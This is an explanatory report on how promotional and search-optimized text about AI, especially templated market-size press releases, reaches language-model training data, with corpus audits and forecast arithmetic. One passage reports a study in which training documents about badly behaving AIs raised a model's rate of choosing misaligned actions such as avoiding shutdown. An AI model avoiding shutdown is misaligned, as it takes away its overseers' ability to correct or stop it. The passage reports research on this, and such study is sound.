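# Promotional and search-optimized text about AI as training data for language models

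## How web text about AI becomes training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquires its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the public web. Companies, publicists and website owners write some of those documents to sell things or attract visitors from search engines, including some about artificial intelligence. Such text might affect what models learn about AI's abilities and risks, or about themselves. The effect depends on how much of it exists, how much is used in training, and what a model picks up from it. Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much AI-related training text is promotional, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

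An example page makes the route into training data easier to follow. The announcement below is invented, but it resembles those that turn up in searches for the size of a technology market.

> AI in Greenhouse Irrigation Market to Reach USD 9.3 Billion by 2035
>
> The global AI in greenhouse irrigation market stood at USD 1.5 billion in 2025 and will grow at a CAGR of 20.0% over the forecast period. Intelligent, self-learning systems are transforming how growers manage water. Request a free sample of the full report.

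The compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly rate that would take a starting value to a forecast value. Here the rate is 20% over ten years, since $1.5 \times 1.20^{10} \approx 9.3$. It adds no evidence beyond the two dollar figures because it is calculated from them.

### From publication to post-training

The publisher puts the announcement on its own site and pays a distribution service to place it on several dozen others. One of the copies then has to be found by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose public archive of web pages supplies most open training corpora (the bodies of text that models learn from). Common Crawl treats the absence of blocking rules as permission to crawl a site, according to its *AI Optimization Is Here* (2025), and it reports that its August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages. A site's priority in the crawl depends on its harmonic centrality,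 a measure of how closely links connect it to the rest of the web, according to Burns's *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026). A copy on a well-linked news site is therefore more likely to be crawled than the original.

Software next extracts the text and discards the rest of the page. This removes logos and colored "sponsored" banners, unless their wording is in the extracted text.

The next steps differ between developers, and some disclose very little. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's refusal to describe how it built the dataset for GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes its whole process, so its Olmo 3 models are the best available illustration. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. It kept 38.8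 billion after removing those that came from blocklisted spam sites, contained stock spam phrases or a lot of repetition, had unusual lengths, or were not in English. The irrigation announcement is tidy English prose and would probably pass, unless its site is on the blocklist.

Duplicate removal then cut the 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies and near-duplicates, which are documents whose wording overlaps heavily with another's. This step would normally reduce the several dozen copies of the announcement to one. The same firm's announcement about AI in greenhouse *lighting* would count as another copy if it shared enough wording with the first.

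At the mixing stage, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Olmo 3's developers used a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, to sort the pages on each topic into twenty tiers. In one example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40 percent is removed and the top 5 percent appears seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those at the start, entered the final mix and supplied 76 percent of its tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

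In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model's internal weights are adjusted in small steps as it processes this mix of text. If the mix includes the announcement, the model gets slightly better at continuing a phrase like "AI in greenhouse irrigation market to reach". Experiments are needed to test whether that amounts to a belief about irrigation.

Midtraining comes next and uses a smaller, more selective mix of data. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion in its pretraining mix. Much of the midtraining data was mathematics, code and question answering, and less than a quarter was high-quality general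 web pages, so the announcement would appear again only if it scored well for quality. Finally, post-training uses examples and feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The announcement itself has no obvious place there, though the feedback may well favor answers that attribute a forecast to the firm that sells it.

A page that one corpus drops can still enter the training data through another. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small models that run on a user's device, lists three web collections among its sources (the web part of Olmo 3's data, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu), all derived from Common Crawl. Deduplication within and across all sources removed 11.6 percent of the tokens, most of it overlap among the Common Crawl derivatives.

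### The kinds of text

Promotional text is meant mainly to sell or advertise, whether or not its claims are true. Search-optimized text, also called SEO (search engine optimization) content, is meant mainly to rank high in search results. A templated market report is a market-size forecast, or the announcement of one, that a publisher makes by putting a new industry name and new figures into a fixed template. The irrigation announcement plausibly fits all three categories, since its title is also roughly what a prospective buyer would type into a search engine.

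AI hype means claims about AI that went beyond the evidence available when they were made. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) has a similar definition, which covers any performance claim, capability narrative or system description without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. In one of Thais's examples, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in 2017 that the industry could realize the vision of self-driving cars "right now". Driverless taxis have since gone into service in several cities, but his claim still counts as hype because it went beyond the evidence available in 2017.

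Some claims cannot be checked this way for a long time. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes promises of a transformed civilization that are set in an undefined future and are nearly impossible to verify now. A market forecast for 2035 is a milder case because it names a date, but it still cannot be verified until then.

AI discourse is the broadest term and covers all text about AI systems, including promotion, news, research, fiction and warnings. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) include both fictional depictions of AI and technical papers about AI systems that scheme against their developers.

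These categories overlap only partly. A chip maker's press release that gives the correct price and delivery date of a new processor is promotional but contains no hype. A news article can be hype without selling anything; *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that exaggerated news stories and viral posts about a new AI tool generate hype as well as report on the technology. Peer-reviewed papers can also contain hype. Stoltz and colleagues point to a 2023 paper in *Nature* in which a Google DeepMind team claimed to have discovered 2.2 million materials, and to a later review that found "scant evidence" of anything new or useful among them.

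Machine-written text can be about subjects other than AI. Common Crawl analyzed 584,107 llms.txt files, which websites publish to describe themselves to language models, and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them. Each file describes its own website, so a bakery's file would be about bread.

The categories researchers use to sort web pages do not exactly match the definitions above. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) divides pages into 24 formats. Press releases fall under organizational news, along with announcements from universities and government agencies. Product pages have their own class, and keyword stuffing goes into a class for spam and ads. A count of any one class will therefore miss some promotion and may include text that isn't promotional. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a five-level "commercial bias" label for how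 far commercial interests shape a document, from none to pure marketing.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much AI marketing is in the training data?" can mean its share of web pages, its share of training tokens after filtering, or its effect on the model. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Promotional text about AI can make up a much smaller or larger share of training data than of crawled pages, depending on which pages the filters remove. Suppose a crawl holds 1,000 pages, of which 100 are AI market announcements of 400 tokens each and 900 are ordinary pages of 1,000 tokens each. The announcements make up 10 percent of the pages. Suppose also that the filters keep 200 of the ordinary pages. If near-duplicate removal cuts the announcements to 20, they supply 8,000 of 208,000 tokens, or 3.8 percent. If their wording differs enough that near-duplicate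 removal misses them, and their clean prose passes every other filter, all 100 remain and supply 40,000 of 240,000 tokens, or nearly 17 percent.

Real filters change proportions by roughly this much. In Wettig and colleagues' corpus, one quality filter reduced the share of product pages from 11.5 percent to 2.8 percent. These pages covered all kinds of products, and presumably few were about AI.

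The announcements' share also depends on the denominator. If 40 of the 220 pages in the smaller invented corpus are about AI, the 20 announcements make up half of the pages about AI but only 3.8 percent of all tokens in the corpus.

Estimating the effect of marketing text is harder than estimating its share of the corpus, because the effect depends on what else the corpus contains on the same question. Suppose five of those 220 pages mention the market for irrigation software, and four of the five are announcements. A model's answer about the size of that market would then be based largely on announcements. The same corpus might contain a dozen pages by radiologists on whether AI can read X-rays, and only one announcement. Marketing would probably influence the answer about irrigation software more, even though its overall share of the corpus is the same for both questions.

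Tice and colleagues found that the effect of documents on a model can't be predicted from their share of training tokens alone. They added synthetic documents about AI behavior to the training text, at about 1 percent of tokens, and then asked the resulting models to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. Without the added documents, the model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Documents about AIs that behave badly raised the figure to 51 percent, and a similar quantity about AIs that behave well lowered it to 9 percent. None of these documents was written as marketing, so the percentages don't measure how strongly market reports affect a model.

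### Training and live search

A chatbot can also repeat the irrigation forecast when it isn't in the training data, because many assistants search the web while they answer and combine the pages they find with what the model already contains. Burns (2025) distinguishes this live retrieval from training in *From SEO to AIO*, a post for search marketers that Common Crawl has since marked as obsolete. Training uses a static snapshot of the web, and the model's knowledge is fixed once training ends, whereas live retrieval fetches current pages when the question arrives.

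If the assistant answers "9.3 billion" with search switched on, the number may come from a page it just fetched, and the answer may change if that page is removed. A number learned in training stays in the weights until the developers train the model further. The obvious way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question with search switched off, but anecdotes rarely include that step. Burns recounts that customers came to his motorcycle repair garage because ChatGPT had sent them, and he concludes that businesses need to be in the training data, but live search would explain the story equally well.

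Marketers are nonetheless getting advice to target the training data itself. In 2025, Burns advised readers to spread their content over several sites so that it survives preprocessing into training datasets, and writes in the 2026 post, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." Removing near-duplicates only partly defeats the tactic of spreading content, because one surviving copy is enough. Burns works for Common Crawl, which benefits when sites admit its crawler, and neither post measures how much inclusion changes what a model says. The posts are better evidence that some people now have a reason to write promotional text with the crawl in mind.

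From here on, this report covers what models learn in training. Live search is relevant mainly because its results are easy to mistake for learned beliefs.

### The worry and the reply

Language models may learn marketing claims as fact. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token regardless of who wrote the text or why, so a claim repeated in hundreds of press releases could outweigh a correction that appears once. Idahl and colleagues give a similar reason for their commercial-bias label, writing that marketing-dominated content "may degrade model objectivity". If the marketing is about AI, a model might also learn an exaggerated account of its own abilities.

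One counterargument is that filtering and post-training solve the problem of promotional text in training data. Filtering rules discard spam, deduplication reduces hundreds of copies to one, and quality scores can favor explanation over sales copy. The corpus also contains skeptical journalism and research, from which a model can learn how far to trust press releases. Post-training can reward answers that cite sources and express uncertainty.

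## AI market reports and press releases: how they are made and spread

Market-size announcements are probably the most regular kind of promotional text about AI, which makes it fairly easy to see how publishers produce them. Market research firms sell long reports on an industry's size and prospects. For example, Grand View Research's *Artificial Intelligence Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* is 125 pages long and costs $4,950 for a single reader. Web crawlers won't normally reach those pages, but they can easily reach the free press releases that firms use to advertise their reports.

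### The template

Polaris Market Research posted *FinTech Market to Reach USD 1,533.29 Billion by 2034* (2026) on openPR, a press-release site, at 9:50 a.m. on September 14. Less than eight minutes later, it posted *AI Integration Platform Market to Reach USD 120.93 Billion by 2034* (2026). Apart from the market's name and the figures, both releases use the same sentence to give the market's value in 2025, its forecast value in 2034 and its compound annual growth rate. Polaris values fintech at $395.38 billion in 2025 and forecasts growth of 16.3 percent a year. It values AI integration platforms at $8.46 billion and forecasts growth of 34.4 percent a year.

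Newswires, which distribute press releases for a fee, carry long runs of similarly worded growth forecasts. In January 2026, nine of ten items in a list of releases at GlobeNewswire (2026) announced that some market "is projected to grow at a CAGR of" some percentage, and all nine came from Lewes, Delaware. The markets included children's apparel, returnable packaging, and lawn and garden equipment. The forecast for AI in agriculture was 9.52 percent, well below the 19.6 percent for mental health apps, so AI markets don't always get the highest forecasts.

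In invidis' *Industry To Witness Amazing Growth, But Then, So Is Every Industry*, a trade editor who covers digital signage describes a Mumbai firm that forecast "Amazing Growth By 2032" for that industry. In the same week, the firm forecast the same for so many other markets, including drywall texture paint and dune buggy tours, that the editor stopped counting after 40.

Grand View Research's *AI in Healthcare Market to Reach USD 505.6 Billion by 2033* (2026) has all the usual parts. The headline gives the forecast and its year. The first paragraph repeats the forecast and adds the base-year value ($36.7 billion in 2025), a second starting value for 2026 ($50.7 billion) and the CAGR (38.90 percent). Several paragraphs on the causes of growth follow, then the firm's market segments ("component, application, technology, end use, and region") and a list of eleven companies, from Microsoft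 to IQVIA. An offer of a free sample appears partway through the text, and a link to the full report appears near the end.

The paragraphs on causes matter most for what a model might learn about AI, because they contain the claims about what AI can do. According to Grand View, AI is "enabling faster diagnosis" and "helping improve diagnostic accuracy". The firm doesn't cite a trial or name a hospital. Such claims may well be true of some systems, but the release doesn't mention errors, failed deployments or safety, which is unsurprising because it advertises a growth forecast.

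Some releases have hardly any content. The headline of Coherent Market Insights' *Artificial Intelligence Market to Boom Worldwide By 2026-2033* (2026) also names Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, but the text before the discount offer ("Up to 40%") contains no market value or growth rate. The firm promises "accurate projections" of production, consumption and gross margin, and an evaluation of "production capabilities, manufacturing trends, and technological advancements". This wording would suit a report on manufactured goods better than one on software, and the firm presumably uses it for both.

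Filling in the template can also introduce errors. *Automation and Data-Driven Advances in AI and Machine Learning Software*, a July 2026 Expert Market Research release on BriefingWire, gives the market's 2020 value as "10 billion USD million". Taken literally, that is ten quadrillion dollars. A person or program apparently put "10 billion" into a slot already followed by "USD million". The forecast runs to 2035 in the headline but only to 2027 in the text. The text also uses the whole phrase "Automation and Data-Driven Advances in AI and Machine Learning Software" mid-sentence as the name of the product.

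### Where the numbers come from

The arithmetic behind a release takes one line. If a market is worth $V_0$ in the base year and grows at a constant rate $g$, its value after $n$ years is

$$V_n = V_0(1+g)^n.$$

A starting value and a constant annual growth rate are enough to calculate a forecast for every later year. The same calculation can be used to find numbers that a headline leaves out. For example, Strategic Revenue Insights' *Artificial Intelligence in Military Market to Reach USD 44.53 Billion by 2035* (2026) starts from $11.20 billion in 2025, which implies growth of 14.8 percent a year.

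It is much harder to find out where the starting value and the growth rate come from. Only one account from inside a report firm seems to be public. *Inside Look Into Scam Market Research* (2019), from the security technology trade publication IPVM, relays the account of an anonymous former employee of a major report publisher. The employee said that analysts there began with a number from a bigger research firm. In the employee's example, Gartner has valued a market at $100 in 2015. The analysts extend that at about 5 percent a year to get $125 for 2019, then choose a further rate "as per their convenience", say 5 to 10 percent, to get $180 for 2024.

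The example is a loose one, since 5 percent growth would give only about $122 in 2019. For the forecast itself the implied rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{180}{125}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 0.076,$$

or 7.6 percent a year. The finished report could then show a yearly series of 125, 134, 145, 156, 167 and 180. At 5 percent the last number would have been 160, and at 10 percent it would have been 201, without any new information about the market.

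According to the same account, analysts also made up the segment sizes. The employee would split a market into 60 percent solutions, 25 percent services and 15 percent maintenance, which divides the $180 into $108, $45 and $27. A few interviewees then confirmed the numbers in return for free summaries and discounts. The buyers were mostly mid-level managers who needed an outside figure to show their superiors. They could bargain a report priced at $5,000 to $7,000 down to $1,000 or $2,000.

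This evidence is thin because it comes from one unnamed person, through a publication that had already attacked the industry, and is about unnamed firms several years before the current AI boom. The former employee also said that 1 to 2 percent of the studies were exceptions, whose analysts had researched them properly.

Later critics have made similar complaints under their own names. In *The Quiet Collapse Of Market Research*, Parmenter (2026) describes "research mills" that produce reports from scraped data, AI-generated text and recycled content. Parmenter, an electronics engineer, tested one by asking for a report on a market like accordions or snow-cone machines, and the firm quoted a price and promised delivery. The test shows that the firm was willing to sell a report on anything, but not that the numbers in the reports are invented.

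Kerry Stevenson's check of a single report is better evidence because other people can repeat it. In Fabbaloo's *Another Very Questionable 3D Print Market Report Emerges* (2025), Stevenson, who has covered 3D printing since 2007, examined a US 3D food printer forecast by the publisher Fact.MR. The forecast listed ten "key players". Stevenson says two of them never brought their food printers to market, two are research organizations, and several others are tiny European companies.

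The growth figures in that report are also slightly inconsistent. Fact.MR forecast an increase of $1,765 million by 2035 and called it growth of 1,412 percent, which implies a starting value of $125 million and a CAGR of 31.2 percent. The published CAGR is 30.7 percent, which comes from starting with the rounded value of $0.13 billion. The discrepancy is harmless, but it suggests that someone calculated the numbers separately and never compared them.

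In its press release, Coherent Market Insights refers to "robust primary and secondary research methodologies" but gives no details. Grand View Research says it has over 425 analysts and consultants and adds more than 1,200 reports a year, or about three per person. That would leave time for real research if most of them write reports.

None of the critics examined an AI forecast, but the published AI figures allow a few checks. Grand View Research once forecast an AI market of $1,811.75 billion in 2030, growing at 37.3 percent a year from 2023. A later edition forecasts growth of 35.9 percent a year from 2025, yet its value for 2030 is exactly the same. These figures imply starting values of about $197 billion for 2023 and $391 billion for 2025. At the older edition's rate, the market would have reached only $371 billion by 2025, so the later edition raised the 2025 value without changing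 the 2030 forecast.

The same thing happened with Grand View Research's forecast for 2033. Web pages advertising one edition list a forecast of $3,497.26 billion, with growth of 31.5 percent a year from 2025. The firm has since repeated the $3,497.26 billion, with growth of 30.6 percent a year from 2026. Somebody may have copied the old endpoint and recalculated the rate, or the firm may have made a year-by-year forecast with uneven growth and kept it. Either way, the "new" forecast is the old one with a later starting date, and repeating it doesn't show whether the original was sound.

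Precedence Research, another publisher, reports suspiciously steady growth. Its *Artificial Intelligence Market Size Worth USD 3,680.47 Bn By 2034* (2025) values the AI market at $638.23 billion in 2024 and $757.58 billion in 2025. A more recent release, which a trade site ran as an article titled *AI Market Size to Surpass USD 4,216.29 Billion by 2035*, gives $900.00 billion for 2026. These figures imply growth of 18.7 percent in 2025, 18.8 percent in 2026, and an average of 18.7 percent a year from then until 2035. By contrast, Gartner's figures for AI spending, reproduced in Communicate Online's *AI spending projected to reach $2.59 trillion in 2026*, rise by 47 percent in 2026 and 35 percent in 2027. The method in the IPVM account would produce a nearly constant rate like Precedence's. But careful forecasters also smooth their numbers, so this is only weak evidence about how Precedence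 works.

### Forecasts for the same year

The table below shows three AI market forecasts for 2035 as examples of the genre, not as estimates to rely on. TimesTech ran the Precedence forecast. Expert Market Research produced the "10 billion USD million" release. The third forecast comes from a report that a large reseller advertised in ResearchAndMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market Industry Trends and Global Forecasts 2025-2035* (2025).

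| Source | Value in 2025 | Stated CAGR | Forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence Research, in TimesTech | $0.76 trillion | 18.73% | $4.22 trillion |
| ResearchAndMarkets | $0.27 trillion | 30.84% | $5.26 trillion |
| Expert Market Research | $3.19 trillion | 32.40% | $52.80 trillion |

The highest forecast is more than twelve times the lowest, but the sources' figures for 2025, which wasn't really a forecast year, already differ by a factor of almost twelve. ResearchAndMarkets' growth rate of 30.84 percent a year also doesn't match its own start and end figures. Growing from $273.6 billion to $5.26 trillion would take eleven years at that rate, and doing it in ten takes 34.4 percent a year.

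Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast worldwide AI spending of $2.59 trillion in 2026, including servers, chips and devices. In July, it forecast spending of $64 billion on AI models and platforms in the same year. Both could be right, although the first figure is about forty times the second. When a sentence gives only a number for "the AI market", neither a reader nor a model trained on that sentence can infer which definition was used.

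Promotional forecasts can also be strangely low. Market Growth Reports' *AI Infrastructure Market to Reach USD 96.12 Billion by 2035* (2026), from November 30, starts at $25.35 billion and applies a growth rate of 14.26 percent a year, which fits a 2025 base year. Gartner puts AI infrastructure spending in 2025 at $976 billion, in a table that Communicate Online reproduces. The release's forecast for 2035 is thus about a tenth of Gartner's figure for 2025. The definitions must differ, but a model that relied on the release would underestimate AI investment.

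Numbers of this kind also appear in documents that are not advertising. A chart in the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, shows the AI market growing from $189 billion in 2023 to about $4.8 trillion in 2033. The note under the chart gives the source as "various online market research reports". UNCTAD's own news item said that the UN report "projects" the $4.8 trillion figure. By August 2026 the figure was in the headline of an article in India's *Deccan Chronicle*, *AI Market To Be $4.8 trillion By 2033* by Sangeetha G, which attributed it to UNCTAD. Filtering every press release out of a training corpus would not remove the UN report or the newspaper article.

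### How one release becomes many pages

Newswires such as PR Newswire, Business Wire and GlobeNewswire post releases on their own sites and send them out in a feed. Partner sites display these releases, usually without an editor choosing them. MarketsandMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market worth $3,638.08 billion by 2033* (2026) appeared on PR Newswire on the morning of June 10 and, the same day, on FinanzNachrichten, a German finance site that advertises more than 12,000 news items every trading day.

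Local newspapers' websites are another common destination. Three Grand View releases from one week in June 2026 appeared on subdomains (separate sections under the main web address) of three American publishers. *On-Device AI Market Set to Surpass USD 75.5 Billion by 2033* (2026) appeared under the *Ironton Tribune*, *AI in Energy Market Projected to Reach USD 22.2 Billion by 2033* (2026) under Pioneer Publishers, and the healthcare release under the *Washington City Paper*. Links to the newspapers' journalism may then help these copies get into Common Crawl.

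The labels on these copies vary. The *Observer-Reporter*, a Pennsylvania newspaper, labels Gartner's May forecast "third-party content" in a notice above the article and states that the site doesn't guarantee its accuracy. The only label on the Grand View copies is the byline "PR Newswire." After software extracts the text, that byline and the prose itself may be the only signs that the page is not a news story.

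Publishers who don't want to pay can use sites such as openPR, which accepts some releases for free, and BriefingWire. The keywords in BriefingWire's page code include "increase google ranking" and "promote my website", which suggests that its customers want to promote their sites and rank higher in search results.

Some copies are rewrites. *Artificial Intelligence Market*, a public page hosted by Anthropic's chatbot Claude, presents Fortune Business Insights' forecast of $2,480.05 billion by 2034 as an article with questions and answers, below a notice that the content is "user-generated and unverified". *Artificial Intelligence Market Emerging Applications Industry Demand and Future Trends*, a page on the note-taking service Notion, gives the same figures with different wording. Neither page shows who made it or whether a person or a model rewrote the text.

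Grand View's figures have spread in the same way. Two unrelated blog sites each have a page called *Artificial Intelligence Market Summary*. Both pages give deep learning a 26.0 percent revenue share, but one attributes it to the increasing use of "deep neural networks" and the other to "growing application in image recognition". Their offers of a free sample are worded identically. Rewrites like these are more likely to survive near-duplicate removal than straight copies.

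Press releases can also become news stories under a reporter's name. *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* (Waugh, 2025), published in the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, describes three linked agencies that sent British journalists hundreds of apparently AI-written releases. Some quoted experts whom the magazine could not trace. Outlets including the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Express* and the *New York Post* ran stories based on the releases. The agencies seem to have wanted links from reputable sites, which raise a client's search ranking. Their clients sold things like plumbing supplies and ski holidays, so this is an example of the method rather than of promotional text about AI.

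Nobody seems to have published a count of AI market releases, but openPR's numbering gives a rough idea of the volume on one site. The site appears to number its releases in order, since the two Polaris releases, under eight minutes apart, have numbers that differ by four. The numbers of Coherent Market Insights' release of June 4, 2026 and Strategic Revenue Insights' release of October 21 differ by 129,741, or about 930 a day. This figure covers every subject the site accepts and may include submissions it never published.

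### How much of the text machines write

Filling a template doesn't require a language model, and the editor at invidis blamed human "boiler room staffers". But publishers now have models, and researchers have tried to measure how much they use them. The scientific publisher Cell Press announced one such study in *AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024*. James Zou of Stanford University and colleagues studied consumer complaints, job postings, and corporate and governmental press releases. On average, 17 percent of the corporate and governmental writing in the study was AI-written. Use rose quickly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

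The method compares the word frequencies of a whole collection with those of human and machine writing, and estimates the mix of the two that fits best. It can't identify which releases a model wrote. Zou's term, "AI-assisted writing", includes text that a person drafted and a model polished, so the headline on Cell Press' press release is a little stronger than the finding.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough estimate of how much of the web as a whole is machine-written. The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They ran one detector of machine-written text on every page and another on the English pages. To estimate how often each detector wrongly flags human writing, they used crawls from before 2022,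 when there was little machine-written text to find. They used texts of known origin to estimate how often each detector misses machine-written text. They then used a statistical model to correct the results for both kinds of error and weight the sample to represent all eligible pages.

In August 2026, about 24 percent of web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was highest, at 27.5 percent, on the sites with the fewest links from well-connected sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. On the best-connected sites, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, it was 11.6 percent. The gap was hardly different among pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and domain types.

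The corrected estimates probably still contain some error. For 2019, when hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text, they range from 0.8 to 4.9 percent depending on how well connected the sites are. A difference of a few points between two groups of sites may therefore mean little, but the gap between 27.5 and 11.6 percent is too large to dismiss as error.

These percentages measure whether AI was used to write a page, whatever its subject. They include a rabbit breeder's page about hutches if a chatbot tidied it up, but not a market report on AI that a person wrote in 2019. The share was 32.8 percent for English-only pages and 29.5 percent for .com pages. AI market releases are mostly both, but Visokay and colleagues did not sort pages by genre, so their figures don't show that about a third of the releases are machine-written. They also counted pages in the crawl before any developer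 had filtered it.

Differences in method may explain why two other measurements from 2026 seem to give a different picture. Pew Research Center also sampled Common Crawl, but only English-language pages, and it reported the share that a single detector flagged without correcting for the detector's errors. Graphite studied newly published English-language articles and found that the machine-written share rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. That is compatible with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found over much of the same period, because they measured all the pages in each crawl, old and new. When the machine-written share of new pages levels off at a high value, the share of all pages keeps rising for years as new pages are added and old ones disappear.

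## Audits of open corpora: how much promotional text and AI text they contain

Researchers have audited some of the many public training corpora. An early audit of Common Crawl, *What's in the Box?* (2021), looked for hate speech and sexually explicit text. Later audits sort pages by subject and type, which makes it possible to count some kinds of promotional page. One team has counted text that mentions AI. A limited search found no audit that measures how much of the text about AI is promotional.

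### Promotional formats in a cleaned crawl

The most detailed figures on formats come from Wettig and colleagues. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and cut it to 200 billion by applying simple rules and removing duplicates. Their system, WebOrganizer, labeled each remaining page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The text was not filtered with a quality classifier, so the shares below describe neither the raw web nor a finished training mix.

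The team wrote the category definitions by hand, had Llama-3.1-405B (a large model from Meta) sort sample pages, and revised the definitions where the model seemed uncertain. Running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much computing power, so they trained two classifiers, each almost three thousand times smaller, to reproduce its labels for topics and formats. The classifiers were trained first on a million pages labeled by a smaller Llama model, then on 80,000 labeled by the large one.

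On test pages, the small classifiers chose the same topic as the large model 93.5 percent of the time and the same format 91.8 percent of the time. Agreement was 80.5 percent for the format with the lowest agreement. These figures exclude pages on which the large model was less than 75 percent confident, about a fifth of pages for format. Pages halfway between news and advertising are probably overrepresented among those excluded. People might also have classified the pages differently from the large model.

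Small classification errors distort the measured shares of small categories the most. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9 percent of the corpus. If 2 percent of them were really organizational news, that category's share would rise from 3.4 to almost 3.9 percent.

| Category | Share of corpus | What the definition includes |
|---|---|---|
| Product Page (format) | 11.5% | Descriptions and promotions of products, services and university courses |
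| News (Org.) (format) | 3.4% | Press releases and blog posts from companies, universities, agencies and nonprofits |
| Listicle (format) | 3.1% | Articles in list form, such as "Top 10" lists |
| Spam / Ads (format) | 2.2% | Spam, keyword stuffing and short advertisements |
| Finance & Business (topic) | 7.5% | Investments, taxes, insurance, marketing and corporate communication |
| Science & Technology (topic) | 4.1% | Natural sciences, mathematics and engineering |

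The four formats add up to 20.2 percent, but this total doesn't measure the promotional share of the corpus because it includes non-promotional text, such as lists of good hiking trails, and leaves out sponsored posts on personal blogs. Search-optimized articles are even harder to identify from these categories, since a readable article written to rank for "best AI writing tools" could be a listicle, a tutorial or a blog post.

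A market report could also fall under several labels. The invented announcement about AI in greenhouse irrigation is a press release, so News (Org.) fits best. The page where the publisher sells the full report is a product page. A copy on a newspaper's website might count as a news article, because the classifiers' input includes the web address as well as the text. The topic could be Finance & Business, Science & Technology, Software, or Industrial, which includes agriculture. The labelers had instructions to choose the most prominent one.

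None of the 24 topics is specific to AI. An explanation of neural networks could go under Science & Technology or Software Development, which includes algorithms, and a page about AI in hospitals would probably go under Health.

Combining topics and formats narrows the search a little. The two are almost independent in this corpus, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means that a page's topic gives no information about its format. If they were fully independent, organizational news about finance and business would make up $0.034 \times 0.075 \approx 0.26$ percent of the corpus. The real figure is probably higher, because companies issue many of the press releases. These pages cover all industries, and there is no published figure for the share about AI. But the labeled corpus is public, so anyone could select these pages and search them for AI.

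### What other labels add

Other audits categorize the web differently and get different results. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) labeled documents from more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots for NVIDIA. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65 percent of them. The homepage category includes both software companies' sales pitches and hobbyists' introductions, so its size is a poor measure of how much text is promotional. Finance was among the rarest subjects, although Finance & Business is the third-largest topic in WebOrganizer. This is probably because WebOrganizer's category also includes marketing, insurance and human resources.

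*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) came closer to labeling promotion directly. Its corpus of 23.6 billion English documents has a page type called "Promotional / Advertisement", with product pages and calls to action as examples. A document can have two page types, so a press release could be both news and promotion. Each document also gets subject codes from a free equivalent of the Dewey Decimal library classification. These codes are sometimes as specific as 006.3, Dewey's number for artificial intelligence. But a subject code for AI would miss many market reports, because a page about AI in irrigation could just as well get the code for agriculture.

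The same team tested how consistently people apply such labels. Six people labeled 1,150 documents, with three people on each half, for subject, page type, depth of reasoning and educational level. The measure of agreement was a variant of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54, averaged over the four labels. Two language models scored 0.81 with each other, and every person agreed more with the models than with the other people.

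Hojel and colleagues take this as a reason to use models as the reference. It could also mean that the models have similar tendencies and so make some of the same mistakes. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own labels, which they checked against a Google model rather than people. The low human scores suggest that the result of an audit of promotion may depend heavily on who labels the text and how precise their instructions are.

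Idahl and colleagues published 18 labels for each of three billion documents, and their commercial-bias label is the closest thing to a direct audit. Most of the documents are in German, Spanish, French and other European languages. The English web pages, about 156 million, all come from the high-quality part of one corpus, where a classifier had already removed low-scoring pages.

Another of the 18 labels is a one-sentence description of the document. Someone could therefore select all documents labeled as having heavy commercial bias and count the descriptions that mention AI. This wouldn't require training a model or even downloading the documents. It would give a first estimate of how much promotional text about AI that one filtered corpus contains, though the estimate would include any labeling errors.

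### The only count of AI text

To study how discussion of AI affects a model's behavior, Tice and colleagues needed a corpus with as little such discussion as possible. The keyword blocklist they used to filter it out flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. These appear to be the only published figures of their kind, but they are a poor estimate of how much of the data is about AI.

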